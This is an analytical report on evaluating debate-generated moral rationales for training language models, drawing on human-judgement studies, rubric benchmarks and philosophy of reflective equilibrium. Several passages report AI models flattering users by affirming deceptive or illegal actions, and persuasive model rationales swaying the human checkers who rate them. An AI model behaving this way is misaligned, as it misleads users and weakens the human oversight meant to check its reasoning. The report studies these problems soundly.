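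Forum verdicts may not be independent either, since commenters can read one another's replies. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) had 2,159 people judge dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, then showed some of them how other users had voted, without any arguments. Of those who saw the votes, 15.9% changed their verdict or became less confident, compared with 5.3% of a control group. Among people who could still become more confident, seeing the votes raised the share who did from 8.6% to 25.9%. So people, like debating models, respond to others' conclusions as well as their reasons, and 32 comments under one post may contain fewer than 32 independent opinions.

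A model may also do well on a test because the test was in its training data. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) avoids trolley problems for this reason, since they are so widely discussed online. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) warns that later models' results on its published scenarios should not count as evidence about unfamiliar cases. The rewriting of the Moral Dilemma Dataset helps, but it screens out only posts that GPT-4o-mini recognises by their style, so posts whose content a model has memorised can remain. The posts also date from 2024, so the training data of models trained in 2026 could easily include the originals.

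The most serious objection to testing a reasons-based method by matching verdicts is that this ignores the reasons. All but one of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed test verdicts, while only 27 assess the quality of the reasoning. None checks whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that produced its verdict. Machidon and colleagues found an example in which the models and most of the annotators reached the same verdict for different reasons. Somebody asks a driver whether people pay in cash at the toll booth, and the driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the toll, but every model marked it as morally wrong, responding to the theft rather than to the question.

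These objections show that a high score proves little, but a mismatch can still show a developer where to look. Machidon and colleagues compare how often people and models choose each reason, and take the average difference:

deviation = average over all reasons of |model's share − people's share|.

Suppose people's reasons in the phone case are 50% privacy, 30% safety and 20% honesty, and a model's are 80%, 10% and 10%. The differences are 30, 20 and 10 points, so the deviation is 20 points. The researchers say this number is a diagnostic, not a score for moral error. It is a reason to read the answers that left out safety, but not evidence that the model should care less about privacy.

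Hosseini and colleagues' results are useful in the same way. They asked about responsibility before asking who should get the kidney, and found that models and people start to disagree when they move from blame to treatment. If they had asked only about the kidney, they wouldn't have known where the disagreement came from. Many people would agree with the models that a hospital shouldn't punish patients for smoking. The step from blame to treatment therefore needs an argument, and a debate about it would be more useful than another debate about who deserves the kidney.

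### Measuring debate-made data before and after training

A developer can apply these measures to the training data before training a model. If nine in ten records about privacy between partners end in the same verdict, while people split roughly in half on the same cases, the model will probably learn to be more certain than people are. The entropy of the values in the records shows whether the debates added considerations or repeated a few popular ones. Comparing the full transcripts with the finished records would show how much variety the judge or the writer removed.

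Next, people judge a set of new dilemmas, each answering before seeing anyone else's verdict. The same model then judges those dilemmas many times both before and after training, with the same prompts and the same amount of randomness. Ideally, the comparison would also include models trained on the versions of the data described in the last section, such as reasons from a single model.

Some gap will remain even if training works perfectly, because both sets of answers are samples. Two groups of 32 people from a population that splits 18 to 14 would differ by about 10 percentage points on average, and two groups of 200 by about 4. A developer can measure this sampling gap directly by splitting the human answers into two random halves and comparing them. Only the part of a model's gap that exceeds it is worth investigating.

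For the phone case, suppose the model says "acceptable" in 20 of 32 answers before training and in all 32 afterwards. Its majority verdict matches the human majority both times, but the gap between its share of "acceptable" answers and the human share grows from 0.06 to 0.44. Debate-made data is quite likely to produce this outcome, because models tend to converge as they argue and the records keep only the verdict they reach.

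| Change after training | What to check first |
|---|---|
| Majority agreement falls where people nearly all agree | Debates in which a fluent case for a bad verdict won |
| The gap grows where people are divided, but majority agreement holds | Whether the records dropped the losing side |
| The gap shrinks where people are divided, but grows where they agree | Whether the model now answers more or less at random |
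| Entropy falls | Which values the judge or the writer left out |
| Entropy rises, but verdicts stay the same | Whether the model only names more values without weighing them |

If the gap grows, the developer still has to decide whether that is a fault. The debates may have raised a good reason that most of the 32 people had not considered, such as the risk that somebody is checking the partner's phone. The developer can test this by showing that reason to a new group of people and asking them to judge the case. If the reason changes their judgement, the first group's 18-to-14 split was a poor target for the model.

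## Whether people can check the reasons

A new reason that changes people's verdict on the phone case may be good or only persuasive. A developer who asks people to check rationales from debates therefore needs to know what makes people approve of a rationale. In studies since 2023, people have usually rated AI models' moral explanations and advice at least as highly as those written by other people.

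### Early ratings

Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed 404 people a question from an advice column with two replies, one from the columnist and one from ChatGPT. They found ChatGPT's reply more balanced, complete and empathetic.

Explanations of why an act is wrong are closer to what a debate would produce. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 68 undergraduates to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong. The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best student answer for each act with GPT-4's first answer. The 286 US adults who compared the pairs did not know that a machine had written half the answers, and they rated GPT-4's as more intelligent,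 rational, trustworthy and fair, but not more compassionate.

The effect size was large (r = 0.64), but it reflects how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4 rather than how far. The median score was 1.4 on a scale from −10 (preferring the student on all ten acts) to 10 (preferring GPT-4 on all ten). Someone who always had a preference would get that score by choosing GPT-4 an average of 5.7 times out of ten.

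*OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, an article on the news site The Decoder, describes two studies by Danica Dillion and colleagues. In the first, 501 US adults rated GPT-3.5's moral explanations slightly above other people's. In the second, another 900 people compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful, but not significantly different in nuance. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* that a rater who reads quickly may have trouble accepting an answer Appiah has thought about for a long time.

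Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly answered this objection by recruiting academics and clergy as well as business students and lay people. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to reduce differences in style. Usefulness ratings on a seven-point scale did not differ significantly between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. When people had to choose, they picked GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, too few to show a clear preference.

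Experienced raters may not recognise a good argument or find it better than an ordinary one. Kilov and colleagues had people compare answers from six models with answers from lay people. On published dilemmas, whose wording already points to the important facts, raters never scored a model significantly below the lay people. On new scenarios with irrelevant details mixed in, they scored three of the six models lower than the lay people at identifying the facts that matter.

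Professional philosophers also answered the new scenarios, and raters scored their answers no higher than the lay people's. The philosophers may have been no better at everyday dilemmas, or the raters may have missed what was better about their answers. On average, 73% of the raters in a comparison sided with the majority, but random choices by eight or nine raters would produce about 64%.

### Style, length and the name on the advice

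*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni and colleagues, mainly objects that LLMs' answers seem morally better because of their style. GPT-4's answers in the original study were also 25% longer than the students' on average, even though the researchers had capped their length, and a longer answer has room for more reasons. In Dillion's comparison, GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its advantage.

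Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, tried to separate style from substance. They collected verdicts and justifications from 30 people and two early OpenAI models, and asked 230 other people whether they agreed. In dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, participants agreed more with the models than with people, by about half a standard deviation. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten one model's answers and add typing errors, participants showed no preference between that model and people.

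This result is weaker evidence about style than it seems. The model whose answers were rewritten had no significant advantage before the rewriting. Most of the preference came from the other model, davinci-003, whose answers were not rewritten. The measure of agreement also combined the verdict with the justification. Davinci-003 was less willing than people to approve of the harmful act in these dilemmas, so some participants may simply have shared its verdict.

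Participants also agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whoever had written them. Garcia and colleagues suggest this is because people favour their own group, but people may also assume that an argument they dislike came from a machine.

Meincke and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by randomly assigning 642 people to three conditions. People who saw only a dilemma preferred to get advice from a human expert 72.6% of the time. People who read both pieces of advice chose the human's 53.2% of the time when the sources were named and 46.3% when they weren't, so naming the sources raised the human's share by about seven points. Reading the advice seems to have had a larger effect, lowering the human's share by 19 points, though part of that drop may be because the question changed from whose advice people would want to which advice was more useful.

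Confidence is another cue. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* lists displays of confidence among the features that make a model seem more human-like when it gives moral advice. If confidence also makes an argument seem better, the words "must" and "should" that a judging model rewarded could sway human checkers too.

A developer can reduce these effects by giving every rationale the same form and hiding its source. The argument's own effect on the person checking it is harder to remove.

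### When the argument changes the checker

Raters usually give their opinion after reading an explanation, which may already have changed their view of the act. Carrasco-Farre (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, concluded that models were already as persuasive as people. Christian Terwiesch, who helped compare GPT-4 with Appiah, told Scientific American that a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that its ethical advice is good.

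*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports an early case. If a model advises one person to look at the phone and another to leave it alone, and both come to agree, their approval supports opposite verdicts.

The clearest evidence that AI advice changes moral behaviour concerns flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or breaking the law. If people affirmed 40 actions out of 100, the models would affirm about 60. In one case that The Decoder quotes, someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate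 that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. After a single interaction with a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to take responsibility and repair their conflicts with other people. If a model separately sided with the woman and with her partner, each might rate its reasoning highly and be less willing to talk to the other.

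Over time, the people a developer recruits as checkers may also have absorbed models' views elsewhere. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. It warns that a model that picks up its users' moral leanings may reinforce them by returning them as advice. If that happens, users who agree with the model would partly be agreeing with its own earlier output.

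### Checklists that experts write first

One way to protect the check is to decide what a good argument must contain before anyone reads it. For *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and another expert reviewed each list. The weights run from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point, and the score is, in effect,

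score = Σ rⱼ|wⱼ| / Σ|wⱼ|,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j. The value rⱼ is 1 if the answer makes a desired point or avoids a fault, and −1 if it doesn't.

A list for the phone case might have these criteria.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Advises asking the partner first | +3 |
| Recognises that a partner under threat may not be free to speak | +3 |
| Points out that nobody knows where the bruises came from | +2 |
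| Advises copying all the messages | −3 |

If an answer does everything right except mention the uncertainty about the bruises, it scores (3 + 3 − 2 + 3) / 11, or 0.64. Presenting the other points confidently can't make up for this omission.

Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so Chiu and colleagues also report a version of the score that corrects for length:

corrected score = score × 1,000 / length in characters.

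The length correction lowers the score of a 2,000-character answer from 0.6 to 0.3, below a 1,000-character answer that scores 0.4. Like a word limit on a critic, this correction may be too harsh on moral arguments.

Chiu and colleagues also checked whether the lists favoured one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote good arguments for one conclusion and another group wrote good arguments for the other. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, which was not a significant difference. A list like this can therefore show whether an argument deals with the right considerations without requiring a particular verdict. But it can't help a developer choose between a good argument for looking at the phone and a good argument for leaving it alone.

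The experts' own good arguments scored only a little above 0.5, so a middling score doesn't necessarily mean weak reasoning. A reasonable argument can leave out many points that another philosopher would include. One reason Zhu and Lazar found for the middling scores is that many criteria combined several demands, for instance that a solution be both "suitable and humane".

Their more general criteria raised the models' scores but made the models harder to tell apart, shrinking the gap between the best and worst from 11.7 points to 7.6. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten criteria for good answers, slightly more than the 3,956 met by the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. A sound argument may lose points under specific criteria because it takes another route, but almost any answer can meet general ones.

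The content of the list also depends on who writes it. Zhu and Lazar had 11 models write their own lists and compared them with the philosophers' lists on 100 dilemmas, chosen to favour the philosophers. Criteria found only in a model's list outnumbered those found only in a philosopher's by 2.26 to 1. The models more often added a demand to separate fact from assumption, which matters a lot when nobody knows what caused the bruises. The philosophers more often added general duties and effects on careers, relationships and institutions. A developer could combine the two kinds of list. However, a model sorted the criteria for the comparison, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' extra criteria are about how to reason and may not count as moral considerations.

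### Testing an argument from both sides

People's verdicts are still useful if the developer collects some from people who haven't yet read an argument. Suppose a developer randomly assigns people to four groups and asks each person whether the woman may read the messages without asking first. The first group reads only the facts. The second also reads the case for looking, the third also reads the case against, and the fourth also reads both cases in random order. The results below are invented.

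| What people read | Share who approve | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| The facts only | 40% | – |
| The case for looking | 60% | +20 points |
| The case against looking | 25% | −15 points |
| Both cases | 42% | +2 points |

The 20-point rise shows that a simple approval check would be misleading. A developer who showed raters only the case for looking would report that most people approve, although most disapprove when they read the facts alone. The rationale could still be good, but the 60% partly measures its persuasiveness, so the developer shouldn't store it as evidence that people accept the verdict.

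Showing people only the case against would also be misleading, because it lowers approval by 15 points. A developer who happened to do this would report that 75% of people disapprove. Approval varies by 35 points depending on which argument people read, so the data should contain both arguments here. If the question were whether someone may read a partner's messages out of idle curiosity, approval might stay below 10% whatever people read, and a single rationale would probably be enough.

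The two-point shift after both cases could mean that people ignored the arguments or that the arguments balanced. Odds help to distinguish these explanations. Approval of 40% means odds of 0.67 (40 to 60). The case for looking raises the odds to 1.5, multiplying them by 2.25, and the case against lowers them to 0.33, multiplying them by 0.5. If both arguments keep their full effect when people read them together, the odds should be

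0.67 × 2.25 × 0.5 = 0.75,

which is 43% approval. The observed 42% is almost exactly that, so neither argument seems to have answered the other. The developer should record the conflict as unresolved and keep both reasons.

If approval had instead been 58% after both cases, the case for looking would have kept nearly all its effect, and the case against would have lost most of its effect. That would be a reason to find out which point answered the objection and include it in the training data. It would be stronger evidence that the objection had been answered than a win in front of a judging model, though people can also be wrong about which side has answered the other.

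With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on a shift is about ten points, so the first two shifts are real and the third could easily be zero. Reliably detecting a true shift of two points would take about 9,500 people per group. The average shift can also be small because many people changed their minds in opposite directions. The developer could detect this by asking the same people before and after, but some people stick to an answer once they have given it.

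A fifth group would help separate the effect of reasons from the effect of style. It would read a text as long and confident as the case for looking, but with an irrelevant reason, such as the age of the phone. If approval rose by 15 points in this group, the real reason would account for only about five of the 20 points.

In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19, a debate helped judges and a single adviser didn't, which gives some grounds for expecting two sides to be safer than one. But the questions in that experiment had known answers. In the phone case, the test shows how people respond to the arguments, and the developer still has to consider whether they should respond that way.

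### Predicting cases that nobody has discussed

A rationale also has implications for other cases, and people can check these without saying whether they like the rationale. Suppose one group judges 20 new cases without reading any argument. The cases might include reading a partner's diary, checking a shared shopping list, and reading the messages of a partner who has gone missing. People in another group predict how most of the first group judged each case. Half of them read the rationale beforehand and half don't. The measure is

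gain = share predicted correctly with the rationale − share predicted correctly without it.

The comparison without a rationale is essential because most people can guess that reading a diary is wrong. If they correctly predict 15 of the 20 verdicts unaided and 18 after reading that people need to choose what they share, the gain is 15 percentage points. A rationale that relationships depend on respect might get high ratings but produce no gain, because it doesn't help readers predict the verdicts about the shopping list or the missing partner.

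Wrong predictions also help the developer revise a rationale. If readers of the privacy rationale predict that people would object to reading a missing partner's messages, but most people approve, the rationale lacks an exception. A debate about that case could supply one, and the developer could then test the revised rationale on another set of cases.

This test limits how much eloquence can help, since a persuasive text that implies nothing definite won't improve anyone's predictions. The result still depends on which cases the developer includes. Kilov and colleagues' results suggest adding irrelevant details to the cases, so that the wording doesn't reveal what matters. The person writing the cases also shouldn't have read the rationale, because people easily think of cases that fit a reason they have just found convincing.

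## Whether an argument can show that a norm holds

A rationale can predict people's verdicts without justifying them. In a society where most people think a husband may open his wife's letters, a rationale that appeals to his authority over the household would help readers predict how people there judge cases about letters, diaries and money. It would therefore do well on the test with 20 new cases. It would explain the norm, but it wouldn't give the wife a good reason to put up with it.

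Explaining a norm means saying what leads people to hold it, such as upbringing, habit or self-interest, while justifying it means showing that people ought to keep it. Debaters can easily confuse the two. If the privacy debater points out that people resent partners who read their messages, that partly explains the norm. But it helps justify the norm only when combined with a moral claim, such as that it is wrong to treat people in ways they have good reason to resent, and anyone can ask for reasons for that claim too.

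### From "is" to "ought"

The philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morality move, without explanation, from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, he found such a deduction "altogether inconceivable". On the most common reading, no moral conclusion follows from premises without moral terms, a view that Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* sums up as "No-Ought-From-Is".

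In the phone case, the bruises, the silence and the phone turned face down are all facts. The survey result "18 of 32 people would accept looking" is also a fact, because it describes what people think. However many facts a debate adds, a verdict still needs a premise about what matters, such as that people are entitled to decide what to share.

Other interpreters think Hume makes a weaker claim in the passage. Some think he ruled out only strict proof and left room for probable arguments. Others think he was describing how people first acquire moral ideas, which requires feelings of approval and disapproval. On this view, someone who already has those ideas could reason from facts to a moral verdict, as Hume often does himself. The common reading also assumes that no factual statement is also a moral judgement, although "she spied on her partner" seems to both describe and condemn.

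These weaker readings suit debate better. If a person already cares about the partner's safety, learning that somebody may be checking the phone can rightly change their verdict. But that concern must have a source. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that any justification must appeal to human judgement at some point, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts.

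### What a valid argument does to belief

In a valid argument, the conclusion can't be false if all the premises are true. Such an argument passes on the support that its premises have and creates none of its own. This has an exact form if a person's confidence in a claim, or credence, is a number from 0 to 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Let the uncertainty U of a claim be 1 minus its credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives the rule for any valid argument:

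U(conclusion) ≤ U(premise 1) + U(premise 2) + …

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) uses matches to illustrate how uncertainty about the premises of a valid argument affects its conclusion. In a matchbox of length 1, matches of length 0.9 and 0.8 must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths represent the credences in two premises, and the overlap represents the credence that both are true. Since the conclusion is true whenever both premises are, the credence in it must also be at least 0.7. If both premises had credence 0.9, the minimum would be 0.8.

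Suppose that someone holds these beliefs about a partner who has gone missing:

- Nobody may read another adult's private messages without permission (credence 0.9).
- The missing partner has not given permission (0.9).
- So nobody may read the missing partner's messages (0.1).

The argument is valid, so this person's credence in the conclusion should be at least 0.8. It is 0.1 because they would search the phone for clues at once. Each row of the table gives a way to remove the conflict.

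| Response | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the conclusion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Give up the general rule | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Doubt both premises | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Give some ground everywhere | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The rule for uncertainty permits all four. Most people would replace the general rule with a narrower one that has an exception for emergencies, since it is hard to doubt that the missing partner never gave permission. But someone might see nothing wrong with secretly tracking a partner's location, and also believe that nobody may look at another adult's private information without permission and that a location history is private. With the same credences, the arithmetic is the same, yet many people in that position would give up the intuition and keep the rule, because logic doesn't determine which belief is more secure.

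A debate can therefore show a person that their beliefs conflict, a conflict they may well have missed. A judge who names a winner also decides which of those beliefs the person must give up.

Longer arguments constrain belief less. Ten necessary premises with a credence of 0.9 each have a total uncertainty of 1, so they set no lower limit on credence in the conclusion. An extra premise helps only when it offers an alternative. Suppose the woman may look if the danger is real (0.9) and either her partner has refused to talk (0.8) or asking would alert whoever is making the threat (0.8). Because only one of the last two premises has to be true, a refined version of the rule counts each of them at half its uncertainty. The total is then 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, which gives a credence of at least 0.7 in the conclusion. If all three had to be true, the minimum would be 0.5. Giovannelli and Kent's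 formula, which rewards a position for the number of its claims, doesn't distinguish necessary premises from alternatives.

### Reflective equilibrium

John Rawls proposed a method for deciding which beliefs to give up, and Norman Daniels developed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from considered judgements, the ones they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. This would exclude a jealous partner's judgement about reading the other's messages. The person then looks for principles that would explain these judgements, and revises either the principles or the judgements when they conflict. Even the firmest convictions are "provisional fixed points" that can be revised.

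In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person only makes their initial judgements consistent. The society in which husbands open letters could reach it easily, because the principle of household authority fits its judgements. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires people to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories, such as what psychologists have learned about people who are constantly watched.

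Daniels adds an independence constraint, which is that a background theory supports a principle only if the theory rests on something other than the judgements that already support the principle. Suppose someone defends the privacy norm with the theory that people need some privacy to form close relationships. If their only reason to believe this theory is that reading a partner's messages seems wrong, they have counted the same judgement twice.

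Critics object that the method can make a false set of beliefs coherent. Defenders reply that a person who has tested their views against every serious rival is at least more credible than one who hasn't, though someone who starts with a fixed commitment to random killing might keep it to the end. Bias is another problem. In one study, the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Philosophers can correct for such effects, as a developer does by swapping the order of two answers, but only once somebody has found them.

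Rawls would also discard judgements that people make without confidence. His critics reply that these may be the ones a person most needs. Someone with far-right views may have only a weak intuition in favour of equality, and if they discard that intuition at the start, no argument can strengthen it. A developer who drops every moral rationale with low agreement scores risks the same mistake.

Rawls's method is for one person, while some later versions draw on the public. In one of them, the philosopher proposes principles and checks them against ordinary people's judgements about particular cases, because those judgements don't come from the philosopher's theory. The method in this report is similar, with debating models in the philosopher's place. Both methods have the weakness that the principles and the judgements belong to different parties. If they conflict, neither party is well placed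 to revise both, because the public hasn't heard the arguments and the philosopher hasn't made the judgements.

Brophy's *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the full method to AI training. It treats the raw text that a model first learns from as untested intuitions, people's comparisons of replies as considered judgements, and the constitution and the model's learned behaviour as principles. Brophy's main criticism is that the constitution is used to correct the model's replies, but a reply that seems right and breaks the constitution rarely leads anyone to change the constitution. One suggested remedy is to have models with different moral outlooks deliberate together and record where they agree and disagree.

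The comparison has a flaw that matters for debate. Brophy counts drafts of the constitution as considered judgements, its principles as principles, and the constitution itself as a background theory. The independence constraint doesn't allow one document to support itself in all three roles. Brophy does concede that a model's constitution is a set of instructions from its designers, not an independently supported theory, and that the designers do the reflecting.

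A debate can help show that a norm holds. When the protection debater narrowed its exception, it revised a principle in response to a hard case, but a judge who only picks a winner cannot record that revision.

### What a debate is evidence of

Suppose the exception (ask first, then look only if there is a new sign of danger) survives a hundred debates with different models, judges and speaking orders. How strongly this supports the exception depends partly on what moral claims are.

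A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, the best argument for treating debate as evidence is the comparison with mathematics. People can't perceive prime numbers, but they learn about them by reasoning, and competent critics tend to refute false claims. Similarly, if critics with different starting points all fail to defeat a proposed exception to a norm, the best explanation may be that the exception holds. Realists then have to rule out other explanations, such as the critics' shared training.

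For a constructivist, a norm holds because a suitable procedure, applied to people's actual moral attitudes, would produce it. The procedure's outcome determines whether the norm holds, as a fair election determines who becomes president, rather than providing evidence of some independent fact. A debate between two models is hardly the right procedure for settling what people owe each other, but it can forecast what they would accept after reflection.

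*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an online essay, turns this forecast into questions that psychologists could test. Can a series of arguments lead people to very different moral views that they are satisfied with? Could one series convince everybody? Is there only one such series? If several series lead to different stable views, a developer who chooses the protocol also helps choose the norm.

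Expressivists hold that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude towards it rather than describing a fact. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have defended more careful versions of this view that keep ordinary talk of moral truth and error. Debate can still be useful on these versions, because attitudes can conflict with one another or depend on false beliefs, and people have attitudes towards their own attitudes. A husband who feels entitled to open his wife's letters may also despise bullies, and an argument can make him see himself as one. Debate then shows which attitudes a person can hold together. A model's own verdict carries little weight unless the model has attitudes, so checking against human judgement matters most.

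The three views have different implications if people hear both cases, take a month to think and still reject the exception. A realist can say that they are mistaken. For a constructivist, their rejection is strong evidence that the norm doesn't hold, at least if the month of thinking was the right kind of procedure. An expressivist has to decide whether to keep approving of the exception, and may do so. The essay calls the question of whether there is a real moral truth "practically inert". That seems hasty, because a developer who is a realist has a reason to keep a norm that well-informed people reject, and a constructivist usually doesn't.

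### Reasons that come after the verdict

All of this assumes that reasons influence verdicts. In 2001, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that they mostly don't. On his account, a quick intuition produces the verdict, and people then look for reasons to defend it, as a lawyer would defend a client. In his best-known example, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, with contraception, and neither is harmed. Many people call it wrong and mention the risk of pregnancy or emotional damage. When an interviewer reminds them that the story rules out these harms, they often keep the verdict and admit that they can't explain it.

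In the comments on the essay on moral epistemology, one person says that attitudes that do change after an argument can revert within days. The essay's writer replies that people do feel pressure to make their moral views consistent, and mentions having moved from conservative Evangelical ethics to utilitarianism, but grants that moral philosophers are an unusual sample.

If Haidt is right, a developer who compares a model's reasons with people's reasons is partly comparing justifications that each produced after reaching a verdict. Batra and colleagues found something similar in debating models, which had often settled on a new answer before they wrote any reasoning. But a reason that comes after a verdict can still be a good one, just as a proof can be sound when the mathematician guessed the theorem first. Haidt's evidence casts doubt on whether people's reasons explain their judgments,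 but it leaves open whether those reasons justify them. He also accepted that one person's reasons can change another person's intuitions, which gives an argument between two parties an advantage over solitary reflection.

The philosopher Alison Hills argues that someone can learn from a reliable adviser that an act is wrong and still not understand why. She describes understanding as a set of abilities, such as explaining the reason in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. She thinks people should generally aim for understanding and not simply defer to an adviser.

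If the woman is told only "you may look", she can't tell from that advice what to do when circumstances change. If she understands that a partner under threat may not be free to choose silence, she can work out that she should stop reading once she knows there is no threat. She can also reject the reason if it doesn't fit what she knows about her partner, so she depends less on the model's reliability. This is perhaps the best argument for training models on reasons, and it doesn't require the model to be a moral authority. Defenders of deference can fairly reply that her partner's safety matters more than her understanding, and that if a reliable adviser tells her to call for help tonight, she should do it.

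### The circle

Suppose next that several debating models, several judging models and a group of people all accept the exception. Their agreement gives less support than it seems to, because their views are not independent. The debating models learned from human writing, which already contains the norm and many of its exceptions, and developers then trained them towards conduct the developers approve of. The judging models have the same background, and the people may have absorbed some of their views from chatbots.

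Agreement between models supports a norm only if it is more likely when the norm is sound than when it isn't. Suppose the models would agree with a probability of 0.9 if the norm is sound and 0.8 if it isn't, because their training alone would usually produce agreement. Their agreement then raises the odds that the norm is sound by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which would move a person's confidence in the norm from 50% to 53%. If three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time all judged the norm sound, the odds would rise by a factor of 12.7, and the same person's confidence would go from 50% to 93%.

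By the same reasoning, agreement is more informative when it goes against the models' training. If debates repeatedly led models to a conclusion that their developers had trained them to avoid, and that most readers rejected at first, shared training would be a poor explanation for the agreement. Skilled persuasion could still explain it, so the developer should ask the readers again some weeks later.

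Anthropic ran into the problem when it asked its model Claude Mythos whether it endorsed its training. The model replied that it was judging its constitution with values the constitution had shaped, and that if any model would endorse whatever constitution it had learned from, its own endorsement was worthless. Earlier Claude models also contributed to the constitution, so some of the influence is circular.

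People also inherit their moral views, from parents, language, religion and evolution, so if inheritance disqualified the models, it would seem to disqualify everybody. This reply shows that an inherited view can still be correct, but it doesn't show that the models' agreement is independent. People have inherited their views from many traditions that developed partly apart, while a handful of developers train the leading models on much the same text. People can also learn that a norm is bad without relying on text. A wife whose letters are opened knows what it is like, whereas a model has at most a written description of her experience.

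### Evolution and the origins of values

A debunking argument discredits a belief by pointing to its origin. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Evolutionary debunkers argue that natural selection undermines our moral beliefs in the same way, because it shaped our values according to what helped our ancestors reproduce, and there is no obvious reason why that process would track moral truth.

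Some debunkers apply this argument to all moral beliefs. If they were right, nobody could say what values a model should have. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible, since a person may reasonably reject a premise rather than give up most of what they believe. Narrower arguments target particular values, such as favouring one's own group or species. In the phone case, a debater could claim that the only reason people think partners may monitor each other is that suspicious ancestors left more descendants. Constructivism doesn't fully protect norms from such arguments. If a norm holds only when it would survive informed reflection, and learning about its evolutionary origin would lead people to drop it, then evidence about that origin is evidence against the norm.

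Debunking arguments are easy to make against the intuitions on either side of a moral question. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment*, an online essay that supports debate between models because it resembles reflective equilibrium, has an imaginary thinker consider whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save five people. The thinker first distrusts the intuition against pushing, since it may have evolved in small groups where harming someone at close quarters was dangerous, and then notices that the wish to save the greater number may also have evolved, as a way to earn favours in return. A judge who accepted each debunking argument as it came could end up with no intuitions left.

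Dale and Saad warn that a model that first encounters debunking arguments after its release may change its values in untested ways. Training it to ignore these arguments is unlikely to work if it is very capable, and training it to accept them all would quickly destroy the values its developers wanted. A model that learns to accept only some could draw the wrong lesson, for instance by moving from "favouring our own species is a tribal prejudice" to "so is caring about friends and family". A model that has learned reasons for its norms is probably more exposed to debunking than one that has learned only verdicts, because an opponent can attack the reasons, though it may also be better at answering those attacks.

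### Whether AI can do philosophy

Some people expect more capable models to escape the circle. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimates a roughly 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The estimate appears in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest post for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. One argument is that people have some philosophical ability even though evolution didn't select for it, so systems that developers train to think clearly could have more.

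One of the two methods the post describes is an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade models on the quality of their reasoning, not on their conclusions. The best models then grade the next generation, which grades the one after. This assumes that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to write. If models trained in different ways converged on an answer, that would be a sign that the answer is true.

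The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues is close to one step of this process, and it made a small model more consistent without improving its moral judgement. If one step can reward the wrong thing, each later generation would inherit the mistake as a standard.

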